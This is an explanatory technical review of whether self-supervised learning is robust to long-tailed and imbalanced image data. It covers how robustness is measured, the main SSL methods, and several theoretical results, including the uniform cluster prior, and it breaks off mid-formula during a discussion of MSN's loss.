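# Does self-supervised learning make models robust to long-tailed and imbalanced data?

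## Long-tailed data, self-supervised learning and how robustness is measured

Self-supervised learning (SSL) trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using a task made from the data itself, such as matching two altered copies of the same photograph. Supervised learning (SL) trains a network to predict labels that people have supplied. Several studies report that SSL features lose less of their usefulness than SL features when a few classes are common in the training data and many are rare.

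The claim matters because engineers need labels to balance the classes in a dataset before training, and without labels they may not know how uneven the classes are. Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* that needing labels to balance the data defeats the purpose of learning without them.

Not everyone accepts the claim. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, a handbook for practitioners by Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), lists poor performance on unbalanced datasets as an important limitation of SSL. In *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data*, Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues (November 2026) still started from the premise that a long-tailed image collection leaves a network's features dense around frequent kinds of image and sparse elsewhere. Some of this disagreement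 is only apparent, because skewed data can harm SSL but harm SL more, and a method that is harmed very little can still be the less accurate of the two.

### Long tails, and what average accuracy hides

In a long-tailed distribution, a few classes are common and many are rare. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a special case of imbalance, requiring a large number of rare classes that are significant together even though each is small. Screening data with 99% healthy patients and 1% sick ones is imbalanced but has no long tail. A Zipfian distribution is a long-tailed distribution in which the frequency of the item of rank k is proportional to 1/k raised to some power. With a power of 1, the tenth most common item appears a tenth as often as the first.

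The imbalance ratio, r, is the frequency of the rarest class divided by the frequency of the most common. It equals 1 for balanced data and shrinks as the skew grows. Many papers use the inverse. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) gives inverse ratios of 256 for ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed subset of the ImageNet photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and 500 for iNaturalist 2018, a naturally skewed set of photographs covering 8,142 species. These correspond to r values of about 0.004 and 0.002. The ratio is a crude summary because it depends on only two classes. A dataset with one rare class and 99 common ones can have the same r as a dataset with 99 rare classes and one common one.

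Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on such data. For example, a test set of 1,000 bird photographs might contain 900 pigeons, 90 gulls and 10 owls (r is about 0.011). A model that correctly classifies every pigeon, 81 of the gulls and none of the owls scores 98.1%, even though it gets every owl wrong. The average of the three per-class accuracies (100%, 90% and 0%) is 63.3%. Researchers in this field therefore usually report that average, or test on equal numbers of images per class.

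Even on a balanced test set, overall accuracy can hide large differences between common and rare classes. When Zhang and colleagues trained a standard network on ImageNet-LT, it classified 46.8% of test images correctly. Its accuracy was 66.9% for classes with more than 100 training images and 12.6% for classes with fewer than 20.

### Why supervised training does badly on rare classes

Standard training draws images at random, so most images in each batch come from the common classes. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function, each image raises the score of its own class and lowers the scores of all the others, so nearly every update lowers a rare class's score. A class with fifteen images also gives the network little to generalise from.

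An image classifier consists of an encoder, which turns each image into a vector of features (the representation), and a final layer, which turns those features into class scores. Imbalanced data harms both. The final layer tends to learn larger weights for common classes and so favours them, whatever the features contain. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues includes a method that trains the encoder on the skewed data, then freezes it and refits only the final layer on class-balanced samples. Accuracy on the rare classes rose from 12.6% to 26.0%, so the supervised features were a good deal better than the original classifier's accuracy suggested. Claims about the robustness of SSL concern features, so a fair comparison is with a supervised encoder whose biased final layer has been replaced.

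The two standard remedies are resampling and reweighting. Resampling shows the network rare classes more often, either by repeating their images or by dropping images of common classes. According to *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), repeating images tends to cause overfitting on the rare classes, while dropping them discards information. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each image by a weight, most simply the inverse of its class's frequency. On ImageNet-LT, this simple version raised rare-class accuracy from 12.6% to 34.0% but cut common-class accuracy from 66.9% to 57.9%. In these forms, both remedies require a class label for every image.

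### The main kinds of self-supervised method

Most of the SSL methods in this literature are joint-embedding methods. They make two views of each image, for instance by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, and train the encoder to give the two views similar features. An encoder could meet that goal without learning anything useful by mapping every input to the same constant vector, a failure called representation collapse (*Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, 2024). The methods differ largely in how they prevent this. Some of the safeguards assume something about how the data divides into groups, which is one way class imbalance could harm these methods.

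Contrastive methods rule out collapse by pushing different images apart. In SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, a batch of N images yields 2N views. For a view i whose partner is j, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

Here z_i is the vector the network computes for view i, sim is cosine similarity, τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar views from dissimilar ones, and the sum runs over the other 2N−1 views. The loss is low when a view is close to its partner and far from the other views. If every image had the same features, all the terms would be equal and the loss would be log(2N−1), well above what distinct features achieve. MoCo works on the same principle but compares each view with a queue of features from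 earlier batches, which a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes.

Clustering methods sort images into groups. SwAV assigns each view to a cluster and trains the network to predict one view's assignment from the other. It avoids collapse by forcing the assignments to fill the clusters evenly. DINO, a self-distillation method, trains a student network to match a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The networks' outputs behave like soft cluster memberships, and subtracting a running mean from the teacher's outputs keeps any one cluster from dominating. MSN similarly matches a partly hidden view to a complete one, and includes a loss term that spreads images across the clusters. Favoring an even spread amounts to a uniform cluster prior, a built-in preference for features that divide the data into groups of about equal size, whereas long-tailed classes are unequal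 in size.

BYOL and SimSiam avoid collapse without negatives or clusters. One branch of the network has an extra module, the predictor, which is trained to predict the other branch's output, and a stop-gradient blocks training signals from flowing into that other branch. This keeps the two branches from drifting together towards a constant output. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021) wrote in *VICReg* that nobody had a clear understanding of how these methods avoid collapse, though later analyses point to the asymmetry between the branches. Balestriero and colleagues note that without the predictor, SimSiam's accuracy on ImageNet falls below 1%.

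VICReg itself states its safeguards openly in the loss:

loss = λ·s(Z, Z′) + μ·[v(Z) + v(Z′)] + ν·[c(Z) + c(Z′)]

Z and Z′ hold the vectors for the two sets of views in a batch. The term s is the average squared distance between the vectors for the two views of an image. The variance term v penalises any feature whose standard deviation across the batch drops below 1, which discourages the model from giving every image the same vector. The covariance term c penalises correlation between features, so that they do not all carry the same information. The constants λ, μ and ν weight the terms.

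MAE, a masked reconstruction method, hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels from the remaining patches. Unlike the methods above, it doesn't compare views and needs no special mechanism to prevent collapse. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) attributes its resistance to collapse to the requirement that the output be faithful to the input, since a network that computed the same features for every image could not reproduce different images.

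### Skew in the unlabelled data, skew in the labels

SSL is usually the first of two stages. In this stage, called pretraining, the network learns a representation from a large, often unlabelled dataset. The second stage adapts the network to a final task using a smaller labelled dataset. Either dataset can be skewed, and studies of the two cases answer different questions. Pretraining imbalance is skew in the first dataset, and label imbalance is skew in the second.

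An experimenter can measure the harm from pretraining imbalance by pretraining one network on a balanced dataset and another on a long-tailed dataset of the same size, then giving both the same balanced labels and comparing their performance. Testing whether SSL is more robust than SL requires repeating the whole comparison with supervised pretraining. Studies commonly run only the first comparison. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) trained SimCLR on balanced and long-tailed subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images, with r = 0.01 in the long-tailed case, and presented the comparison as evidence that long tails are a challenge for SSL. They may well be, but the comparison included only SimCLR, so it doesn't show whether SL would have lost more.

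A study of label imbalance holds the skewed labels fixed and varies the starting point, for example random weights against weights from SSL. It tests whether SSL pretraining helps somebody whose labels are skewed, and the answer can be yes even if the unlabelled data was perfectly balanced. Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on ImageNet-LT, adding a self-supervised starting point to four existing methods for long-tailed data:

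| Method for long-tailed labels | Overall accuracy, without → with SSL pretraining | Rare-class accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced resampling | 47.4% → 49.0% | 32.4% → 20.5% |
| Balanced softmax (a reweighted loss) | 50.5% → 52.3% | 28.5% → 30.4% |
| Encoder and final layer trained separately | 50.3% → 53.3% | 26.0% → 28.3% |
| SADE (several specialised classifiers combined) | 57.8% → 58.6% | 41.0% → 42.4% |

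Overall accuracy rose every time, but with resampling, accuracy on the rare classes fell by almost twelve points and the entire gain came from the common classes. A report that pretraining "helps under imbalance" can therefore be correct about average accuracy even when pretraining hurts the rare classes, which were the original concern.

Both kinds of skew often occur together. A hospital that pretrains on its own scans and then labels a few thousand of them has few examples of a rare disease at both stages. If the final model misses that disease, its accuracy alone is not enough to tell which stage caused the error.

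### How researchers test a representation

The most common test is the linear probe, which trains a linear classifier on the features of a frozen encoder. A linear classifier has limited power, so its accuracy depends heavily on what the features already contain. The related k-nearest-neighbour test labels an image by a vote among the training images with the most similar features.

Fine-tuning instead adjusts the whole network, including the encoder, on the labelled data. Huang, Pareek and colleagues (2023), in *Self-supervised learning for medical image classification*, describe the choice between these two approaches as the main one in adapting a pretrained model. The choice can change the result because fine-tuning can repair weaknesses in the features, so a small difference after fine-tuning does not mean that the original features were equally good. The two tests also favour different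 methods. Balestriero and colleagues report that contrastive methods tend to perform worse than masked reconstruction under fine-tuning, and that the MAE paper argued against relying on linear probes at all.

The test data also matters. An in-domain test uses the same kinds of images and classes as pretraining, normally in balanced form. An out-of-domain test uses another dataset, so a network pretrained on general photographs might have to distinguish between car models. Liu and colleagues used linear probes for in-domain tests and fine-tuning for out-of-domain tests. This follows common practice, but it means that the two sets of results differ in both test data and evaluation method.

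### The relative gap and its limits

The measure of robustness that Liu and colleagues brought to SSL is the relative gap, the share of accuracy a method loses when its pretraining data is imbalanced instead of balanced:

relative gap = (A_balanced − A_imbalanced) / A_balanced

Both accuracies come from the same method, the same amount of pretraining data and the same test. A small gap means that skew did little harm. An invented example shows how it works:

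| Invented example | Balanced pretraining | Imbalanced pretraining | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL | 90% | 81% | 10% |
| SSL | 70% | 68% | 2.9% |

By this measure, SSL is much more robust than SL. However, SL is more accurate on both datasets, so it is the better choice for this task. Even an encoder with random weights and no pretraining has a relative gap of exactly zero, because the pretraining data cannot affect it. The relative gap is therefore only informative alongside the accuracies used to calculate it.

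The relative gap is also an average over classes. Suppose that SSL's two-point loss in the example comes from a balanced test with 100 classes. SSL could lose two points on every class, or twenty points on each of the ten rarest and nothing on the rest. The relative gap is 2.9% in both cases, but the second is the failure that people fear from long-tailed data. Ruling it out requires separate accuracies for the rare classes.

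The measure also requires a balanced version of the imbalanced dataset. Researchers can make one for ImageNet-LT by resampling the full ImageNet. Naturally skewed collections such as iNaturalist have no larger pool to resample, so Zhang and colleagues had to leave iNaturalist out when they computed relative accuracy, a similar ratio for methods that train on skewed labels. Substituting a different balanced dataset does not solve the problem. Balestriero and colleagues compared pretraining on ImageNet with pretraining directly on iNaturalist 2018, testing on iNaturalist both times. When they switched from ImageNet to iNaturalist pretraining, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 28.6% for SimCLR and from 40.5% to 29.1% for MSN, but only from 38.8% to 37.0% for VICReg. This may mean that some SSL methods tolerate long tails much better than others. But iNaturalist also requires much finer distinctions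 than ImageNet, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the skew.

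## Mathematical arguments that label-free features help rare classes

When a class has only ten training images, most of the features that could identify it have to come from the common classes. Liu and colleagues base their explanation of SSL's robustness on this. Supervised training favours features that predict labels, and when nearly all the labels belong to common classes, those are the features that tell common classes apart. SSL doesn't use labels, so it may also learn other regular variation in the common images, some of which may happen to distinguish a rare class. Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a small artificial problem.

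### A model with two common classes and one rare class

Each input x is a vector with d coordinates, and e1 and e2 are two perpendicular directions of length 1. The three classes generate data as follows:

common class 1: x = e1 − qτe2 + ρξ

common class 2: x = −e1 − qτe2 + ρξ

rare class 3: x = e2 + ρξ

Here q is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The constant τ controls how strongly the common images vary along e2, and ρ controls the amount of noise. Position along e1 separates the two common classes. Position along e2 identifies the rare class but doesn't help separate the common ones. In the earlier bird example, e1 might be the difference in beak shape between pigeons and gulls, and e2 the brownness of the plumage, which varies within both species and also helps identify owls.

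The supervised model is a two-layer linear network that computes the class scores W2W1x. Training minimises

‖W1ᵀW1‖² + ‖W2ᵀW2‖²

on the condition that, for every training image, the correct class scores at least 1 more than any other. (‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.) The first layer, W1, then serves as the representation.

The self-supervised model resembles SimSiam without its predictor and stop-gradient. It adds two independent random perturbations to each image to make two views, x′ and x″, and minimises

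−average of (Wx′)·(Wx″) + ½‖WᵀW‖²

The first term rewards similar features for the two views, and the second stops W from growing without limit.

Theorem 3.1 sets ρ = d^(−1/5) and τ = d^(1/5). It assumes a very large number of common images (polynomial in d) and at most d^(1/5) rare ones. For any number of features m ≥ 3, two statements then hold with probability at least 1 − O(e^(−d^(1/10))):

- **SL:** the squared components of the feature vectors along e2 add up to at most O(d^(−1/10)).
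- **SSL:** the part of e2 that the features can represent has length at least 1 − O(d^(−1/5)).

O(·) means "at most some constant times". As d grows, the supervised features lose e2 entirely and the self-supervised features recover all of it.

### Why one objective drops e2 and the other keeps it

With d = 100,000, the theorem's settings give τ = 10, ρ = 0.1 and at most 10 rare images. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because the theorem is asymptotic and its constants are unspecified. At this size, the supervised bound is an unknown constant times 0.32, which guarantees little.

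The supervised problem reduces to choosing three score vectors, w1, w2 and w3, with the smallest total squared length that satisfies the margin condition. For the common classes, w1 = e1 and w2 = −e1 satisfy it with a total squared length of 2. The network can then fit the rare class in two ways.

It could use the real signal and set w3 = e2, which costs 1. (Sharing the work among all three vectors lowers the extra cost only to about two-thirds.) Or it could memorise the noise. Each coordinate of the noise is small, but over 100,000 coordinates the noise in a single image has a length of about 32, against 1 for the signal along e2. Noise vectors from different images are also nearly perpendicular. The network can therefore add up the noise vectors of the ten rare images and scale down the result, and this w3 gives each of those images a score of about 1 and everything else a score near 0.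 Its squared length is about

n3/(ρ²d) = 10/(0.01 × 100,000) = 0.01

where n3 is the number of rare images. Memorising costs about a hundredth as much as setting w3 = e2, so the objective favours it. A new rare image has different noise, and w3 gives it a score near 0.

The proof uses the memorising solution to show that the minimum of the objective is at most slightly above 2. Separating the common classes from the rare one already contributes almost 2 along e1, so the contribution along e2 must be small.

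The self-supervised objective works differently. Averaged over the perturbations, minimising it is equivalent to finding the matrix WᵀW closest to M, the average of xxᵀ over the data. With m features, the best choice keeps the m directions in which the data has the largest second moment, meaning the average squared value along that direction. For the common images, the second moments are:

| Direction | Formula | Value |
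|---|---|---|
| e2 | τ²/2 + ρ² | about 50 |
| e1 | 1 + ρ² | about 1 |
| Each of the other 99,998 | ρ² | 0.01 |

An encoder with three features keeps e2 first and e1 second, which leaves one feature for noise. The ten rare images contribute almost nothing to this ranking, so the encoder would find e2 even if the dataset contained none.

### The assumption that carries the result

The theorem therefore depends on the common classes varying strongly along e2, the direction that marks the rare class. If τ were 0, the common images would have a second moment of 0.01 along e2, the same as along any noise direction. The rare images add to this only in proportion to their share of the data. Ten in a million would raise it by 0.00001, far too little to stand out. A class making up 5% of the data would raise it by 0.05 and could be found even if the common classes didn't vary strongly along e2.

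The model also leaves out strong but useless variation, and with such variation a moderate τ may not be enough either. Suppose τ = 1, so that e2 has a second moment of about 0.5, and add three directions for brightness, camera angle and background, each with a second moment of 5. An encoder with three features would keep those three and drop both e1 and e2, while supervised training would still learn e1. SSL would then be worse than supervised training on the common classes and no better on the rare one.

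Label-free features could plausibly help with some rare diseases and not others. Heart size varies among healthy people, so an encoder trained on ordinary chest X-rays may learn to represent it, which would help with a rare disease that enlarges the heart. Auer rods, needle-shaped structures inside immature white blood cells, are a sign of certain leukaemias and do not occur in normal cells. An archive made up almost entirely of normal blood cells therefore has almost no variation of this kind to learn from. Random cropping could also cut the rod out of one view, and training would then push the encoder to ignore it.

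### A test with half-images

Liu and colleagues also tested the idea on altered CIFAR-10 images. Five common classes had 5,000 images each, and five rare classes had 10 each (r = 0.002). In a common image, the left half showed an object of the labelled class and the right half came from a random CIFAR-10 image. In a rare image, the left half was blank and the right half showed the object. The right halves of the common images thus corresponded to e2, because they did not help predict the common labels but resembled the parts that identified the rare classes.

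The researchers trained one network with SimCLR and another with labels, then tested each with a linear probe trained on 25,000 labelled images of the five rare classes. Random guessing among these classes would give 20% accuracy.

| Pretraining | Accuracy on the rare classes |
|---|---|
| SimCLR on all the images | 70.1% |
| SL on all the images | 44.3% |
| SL on the 50 rare images only | 36.5% |

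The 36.5% accuracy was nearly the same as that of a network with random weights, so the network had learned almost nothing from the rare images alone. Maps of the image regions that activated each network were consistent with the explanation, showing that the supervised network responded mainly to the left halves and the SimCLR network to both halves.

This is good evidence that the mechanism can operate in a real network with a standard SSL method. It is weak evidence about how often the mechanism operates in ordinary data, because the experiment's design makes the theorem's assumption hold unusually well. SimCLR had plenty of unlabelled examples of what it later had to recognise. If the random right halves came evenly from all ten classes, about 12,500 of the common images contained half an object from a "rare" class.

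### Yang and Xu's theorem about skewed labels

Liu and colleagues' theorem concerns skew in the pretraining data. An earlier argument by Yang and Xu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Improving Class-Imbalanced Learning*, concerns skewed labels. In their model, a rare positive class and a common negative class are both Gaussian clouds centred on zero:

rare: X ~ N(0, σ²I)

common: X ~ N(0, βσ²I), with β > 3

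The classes differ only in spread, so one forms a small cloud and the other a larger cloud around the same centre. A linear classifier separates them poorly because its boundary is flat. Yang and Xu prove that linear classifiers of the form sign(θ·X + b), with b > 0, misclassify at least a quarter of cases on the raw inputs.

They then suppose that self-supervised pretraining has produced the feature Z = k1‖X‖² + k2, with positive constants k1 and k2. This is essentially the squared distance from the centre, and a single threshold on it separates the classes well. With d = 1,000, σ = 1 and β = 4, the squared distance averages about 1,000 for the rare class, with a standard deviation of 45, and about 4,000 for the common class, with a standard deviation of 179, so a threshold near 2,500 misclassifies almost no points.

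The theorem places the threshold midway between the average Z of the labelled examples in each class. Skewed labels can harm this classifier only by making the rare class's average unreliable. The bound on the chance of a bad threshold includes the term 2e^(−N₊dδ²/8), where N₊ is the number of rare labelled examples and δ is the tolerated error in the averages. In the example above, with δ = 0.3, one labelled example per class guarantees an error rate below 1.3% with probability above 99.99%.

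The contrast with raw inputs depends partly on requiring b > 0, which rules out the classifier that always answers "common". That classifier would be wrong only 1% of the time if the rare class made up 1% of the data. Average per-class accuracy avoids this problem, and raw inputs still do badly on it. With β = 4, no linear classifier on raw inputs exceeds about 58%.

A more serious weakness is that the theorem assumes the useful feature instead of deriving it from an SSL objective. A supervised network with a suitable hidden layer could also compute ‖X‖², and the theorem does not compare the two approaches. It shows that a good feature makes a classifier tolerant of skewed labels, but not that SSL finds such a feature.

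Zhang, Zheng and Gu (2023), in *Dive into the Details of Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, raised the related objection that Yang and Xu's theory assumes either balanced classes or learned features that are unaffected by skew in the unlabelled data. The theorem above does not assume balanced classes, since it allows the rare class any share up to one half. But it does assume that skew leaves the features unaffected, because the formula for Z stays the same however few rare examples the pretraining data contains. The theorem therefore cannot show what happens when a hospital pretrains on the same skewed scans that it later labels.

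### Recent theory of contrastive training on skewed data

Later work analyses contrastive losses closer to SimCLR's. In *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed the weights of a one-layer Transformer, a network whose attention mechanism combines information from different parts of an input. In their setup, each part combines a few features from a fixed list with noise, and some features occur more often than others. Early in training, the neurons' weights grow along each feature at a rate that depends on its frequency. Some neurons then specialise in a single feature while others learn mixtures, and finally the weights settle.

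At the end of training, the upper limit on a feature's strength within a neuron is proportional to its frequency. A feature that appears a tenth as often as the commonest has a limit a tenth as high. Liao and colleagues also conclude that imbalance leaves fewer neurons specialised in a single feature. Their theorem supports this less firmly, because it gives only a minimum number of such neurons, of order

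m·d^(−(ε_max/ε_min)²)

where m is the number of neurons and ε_max/ε_min is the ratio of the highest feature frequency to the lowest. With 100 features and a ratio of only 2, this is m divided by 100 million. A minimum that small guarantees nothing for a network of ordinary size, and it does not show that the true number is low.

Liao and colleagues' analysis has no supervised comparison, so it cannot show which kind of training the skew harms more. It clarifies Liu and colleagues' result because it concerns skew in how often features occur, and a rare class can depend on a common feature. In Liu and colleagues' model, half of the common images have a large component along e2. The analysis suggests that contrastive training would learn a feature that frequent, but that a feature found only in the rare class, such as the Auer rod, would be weak.

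The most favourable result comes from Bansal, Kavis and Sanghavi (2024), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Gaussian Mixture Models*. They model the data as Gaussian clouds, one per class, with different centres, the same shape and any class frequencies. They prove that a linear encoder trained with InfoNCE, the type of loss SimCLR uses, recovers exactly the directions needed to separate the classes. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical supervised method, finds the same directions with full labels. In principle, the encoder keeps the direction that separates a class making up 0.1% of the data, whether or not the common classes vary along it.

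That conclusion is stronger than Liu and colleagues', but it needs stronger assumptions. It assumes infinite data, so there is no noise to memorise. The theorem identifies the directions but not how much weight each receives, so the rare direction could be present with little weight. Most importantly, exact recovery requires the two members of every positive pair to be independent draws from the same class. Two crops of one photograph are not independent, because they also share features such as the background and lighting. Pairing different images of the same class normally takes labels, and Bansal and colleagues used class labels to form the pairs in their tests on photographs.

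Rarity does matter in their second result, for a simplified SimSiam loss that penalises large features with weight ξ. The encoder is certain to keep every separating direction only if

ξ < δλ/(1 + λ)

Here δ is the probability that a pair is deliberately drawn from one class (unrelated to the δ in Yang and Xu's bound), and λ measures the weakest separation between classes, weighting each class by its frequency. Suppose δ = 1 and a class's centre lies two standard deviations out along a direction of its own. If the class makes up a quarter of the data, λ is 1 and ξ can be as high as 0.5. If it makes up 0.1%, λ is 0.004 and the limit on ξ falls to about 0.004. A penalty that is harmless on balanced data could therefore remove the rare class's direction on skewed data.

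### When rare classes merge

The strongest recent theorem is evidence against SSL. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2026) derives the arrangement of features that minimises a contrastive loss when the encoder can produce any arrangement. It assumes that feature vectors have length at most 1 and that both members of a positive pair belong to the same class. With balanced classes, the best arrangement shrinks each class to a point and spaces the points evenly. With one majority class and two or more equally rare classes, the rare classes all merge into a single point once the majority's share reaches 92.9%, so no classifier could tell them apart. Earlier work on contrastive learning had proved such a merger only in the limit as the rare classes' share of the data approaches zero.

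The cause is that the loss pushes rare images away from both the majority and each other, and these two goals conflict. A rare class is farthest from the majority at the point directly opposite it. There is only one such point, so rare classes can move apart only by moving closer to the majority. Distance from the majority counts for far more in the loss than distance between rare images, because if the majority makes up 93% of the data, a random pair contains one majority and one rare image 13% of the time, and two rare images only 0.5% of the time.

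A 92.9% share is sufficient but not necessary for a merger, so rare classes may merge at lower shares. This threshold holds for any number of negative examples. The theorem covers only extreme skew. It does not apply to ImageNet-LT, whose largest class has about 1% of the images, but it could apply to screening data in which 99% of patients are healthy and several diseases are about equally rare. The merger does not occur if features cannot be negative, as when the encoder ends in a ReLU layer (which replaces negative values with zero), and there are at least as many features as classes. The best arrangement then places all the classes at right angles to one another, however skewed the data.

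The theorem by Nguyen and colleagues does not fit SimCLR well, although they present it as covering unsupervised training. They look for the best arrangement only among those in which every class has already shrunk to a point. In SimCLR, both views come from one photograph, so a fully flexible encoder can do better by giving each photograph its own direction. With two equally common classes and many negatives, shrinking each class to a point gives a loss of about 0.45 in their formula, while spreading all the photographs evenly through a high-dimensional space gives about 0.31. Their experiments also used class labels to choose positive pairs, even in the version they call unsupervised. The theorem is more convincing for contrastive training in which positive pairs share a class and little else.

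It also does not show that SSL is less robust than SL. Nguyen and colleagues prove the same kind of merger for supervised contrastive learning, with a threshold of 94.4%, and cite earlier proofs that ordinary supervised classifiers merge rare classes under extreme skew. Both of their thresholds are only sufficient conditions, so the small difference between them does not indicate which kind of training would fail first.

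## Self-supervised objectives as clustering, and their preference for equal-sized clusters

Many SSL methods group similar images, either explicitly or as a side effect of their loss. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this about rare classes. Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning*, were hopeful that it would help. They tried SSL in simulated agents because, in theory, many SSL methods should group similar data points "somewhat irrespectively of the frequency" of those points. For example, if owls look more like other owls than like pigeons, they should form their own group even when the dataset has only ten of them.

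*The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) argues that several common methods are biased toward groups of about equal size. Given many images of pigeons and few of owls, such a method would tend to split the pigeons into several groups and scatter the owls among them.

### Self-labelling and SwAV

Chan and colleagues cited self-labelling, SwAV and the spectral contrastive loss as methods that can be interpreted as clustering. Self-labelling and SwAV are surprising choices, because both force their clusters to be equal-sized.

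In *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) alternated between training a network to predict a cluster label for each image and reassigning the labels to match the network's predictions as closely as possible. Without another constraint, every image could end up with the same label, which the network would predict perfectly. They prevented this by requiring each of the K labels to cover exactly N/K of the N images.

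They also show that this rule maximises the information that a label gives about which image it belongs to:

I = H(y) − H(y|i)

Here H(y) is the entropy of the labels, which is highest when the images are spread evenly over them, and H(y|i) is the remaining uncertainty about the label of a given image. With two labels and no such uncertainty, an even split gives I = 0.69, while a split of 95% to 5% gives only 0.20. A feature that marks a rare class therefore scores much lower than one that divides the data in half, whatever the halves contain.

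*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) applies the same rule to one batch of images at a time. Its method, SwAV, learns prototype vectors that serve as cluster centres. For each batch, SwAV rescales the table of similarities between images and prototypes until every prototype receives an equal share of the batch.

### Contrastive learning as spectral clustering

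The spectral contrastive loss supports the hopeful reading much better. In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) derived the loss from a graph of augmented images. The nodes are all the crops, recolourings and other altered copies that could be made from any photograph in the population. The weight of the edge between two nodes is the probability that a random photograph produces both. A crop of an owl and a crop of a pigeon almost never come from the same photograph, so the edge between them has almost no weight. Two very different owls may have no direct edge either, but a chain of intermediate owls can connect them.

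Spectral clustering is an older method for finding groups in such a graph. It divides each edge weight by the square root of the product of the two nodes' total weights, puts the results in a matrix, and uses the matrix's leading eigenvectors as features. HaoChen and colleagues proved that an encoder f learns equivalent features, as far as a linear probe is concerned, by minimising

loss = −2 · average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

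where x and x⁺ are two views of one photograph, and x⁻ is a view of a photograph drawn independently.

Learning a rare class can lower the loss as much as learning a common one. Suppose a class makes up a share p of the data and has no edges to other classes. The encoder can give it its own feature, equal to 1/√p on its images and 0 on all others. This feature contributes −2 · p · (1/p) = −2 to the first term of the loss and p² · (1/p²) = 1 to the second, so it lowers the loss by 1 whether the class makes up half the data or 0.1% of it.

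That independence requires large feature values, about 32 (1/√p) for a class with 0.1% of the data. SimCLR compares only the directions of its vectors, so they all effectively have length 1. If the spectral loss had the same limit, the 0.1% class could lower it by only about 0.002, compared with 0.75 for a class with half the data.

The encoder also needs enough features. If the pigeons fall into 500 loosely connected groups, according to pose and background, and the encoder has only 100 features, it may use them all to separate groups of pigeons and have none left for the owls. HaoChen and colleagues' main guarantee therefore requires more than twice as many features as there are clusters in the graph. The error of a linear probe is then at most of order α/ρ², ignoring logarithmic factors. The term α bounds how often a good classifier would misclassify an image from one augmented view, and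 ρ measures how tightly connected each cluster is.

This error is a share of all images, so if owls are 0.1% of the data, a model with an error of 0.1% could still misclassify every owl. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data, in which intermediate images connect the owls. With only ten real photographs, each owl might end up in a group of its own.

### Why k-means prefers equal sizes

Assran and colleagues start from k-means, a standard method that divides points into K clusters so as to minimise the total squared distance between each point and the centre of its cluster:

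cost = Σ_k Σ_{x in cluster k} ‖x − μ_k‖²

where μ_k is the average of the points in cluster k. The same cost has a pairwise form:

cost = Σ_k (1/(2n_k)) Σ_{x, x′ in cluster k} ‖x − x′‖²

where n_k is the number of points in the cluster. The pairwise form needs no centres, so a loss that only compares pairs of images can still amount to k-means.

The cost has no term for cluster size, but it can still favour equal clusters. Take 1,000 points in a plane, with x spread uniformly from 0 to 10. The points belong to two classes, and one class lies 6 units above the other in the y direction. Two ways to form two clusters are to separate the classes or to ignore them and cut at x = 5:

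| Division | 500 points in each class | 950 and 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| By class | 8,333 | 8,333 |
| At x = 5 | 11,083 | 3,793 |

Separating the classes leaves the full spread along x, which gives a squared error of 8.33 per point. Cutting at x = 5 reduces this part of the error to 2.08 per point but puts both classes in each cluster. With equal classes, the mixing adds 9 per point, so separating the classes gives the lower total error. With 950 and 50 points, the mixing adds only 1.71 per point because most points in each cluster come from the large class. K-means then minimizes the error by cutting the large class in two and dividing the small one between the halves. This happens when the smaller class makes up less than about 22% of the data.

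Merging groups of n₁ and n₂ points whose centres are a distance D apart adds D²n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) to the k-means loss. When one group is much smaller than the other, this is roughly D² times the number of points in the smaller group, so merging a rare class into a common one adds little to the loss. Under the spectral loss, by contrast, a well-separated rare class counts as much as a common one.

K-means can still separate out a rare class if it is distinctive enough. If the classes in the example were 12 units apart instead of 6, cutting at x = 5 would give a k-means objective of 8,923, and separating the classes would again give a lower value. This matters for SSL because the encoder determines where the points lie and could in principle move the classes apart. A third cluster also helps. With the classes 6 units apart, giving the 50 rare points their own cluster and halving the large class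 gives an objective of 2,396, while cutting all the points into three equal strips along x gives 2,636.

### How the losses reduce to k-means

Assran and colleagues argue that SwAV, MSN, VICReg and SimCLR are all variants of k-means. The argument is most direct for SwAV. When each image is assigned almost entirely to one prototype, SwAV's equal-share rule corresponds to k-means with every cluster size fixed at N/K. In the example with 950 and 50 points, two clusters of 500 could not separate the classes.

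MSN encourages equal sizes without requiring them. Its loss is

loss = average of H(p⁺, p) − λH(p̄)

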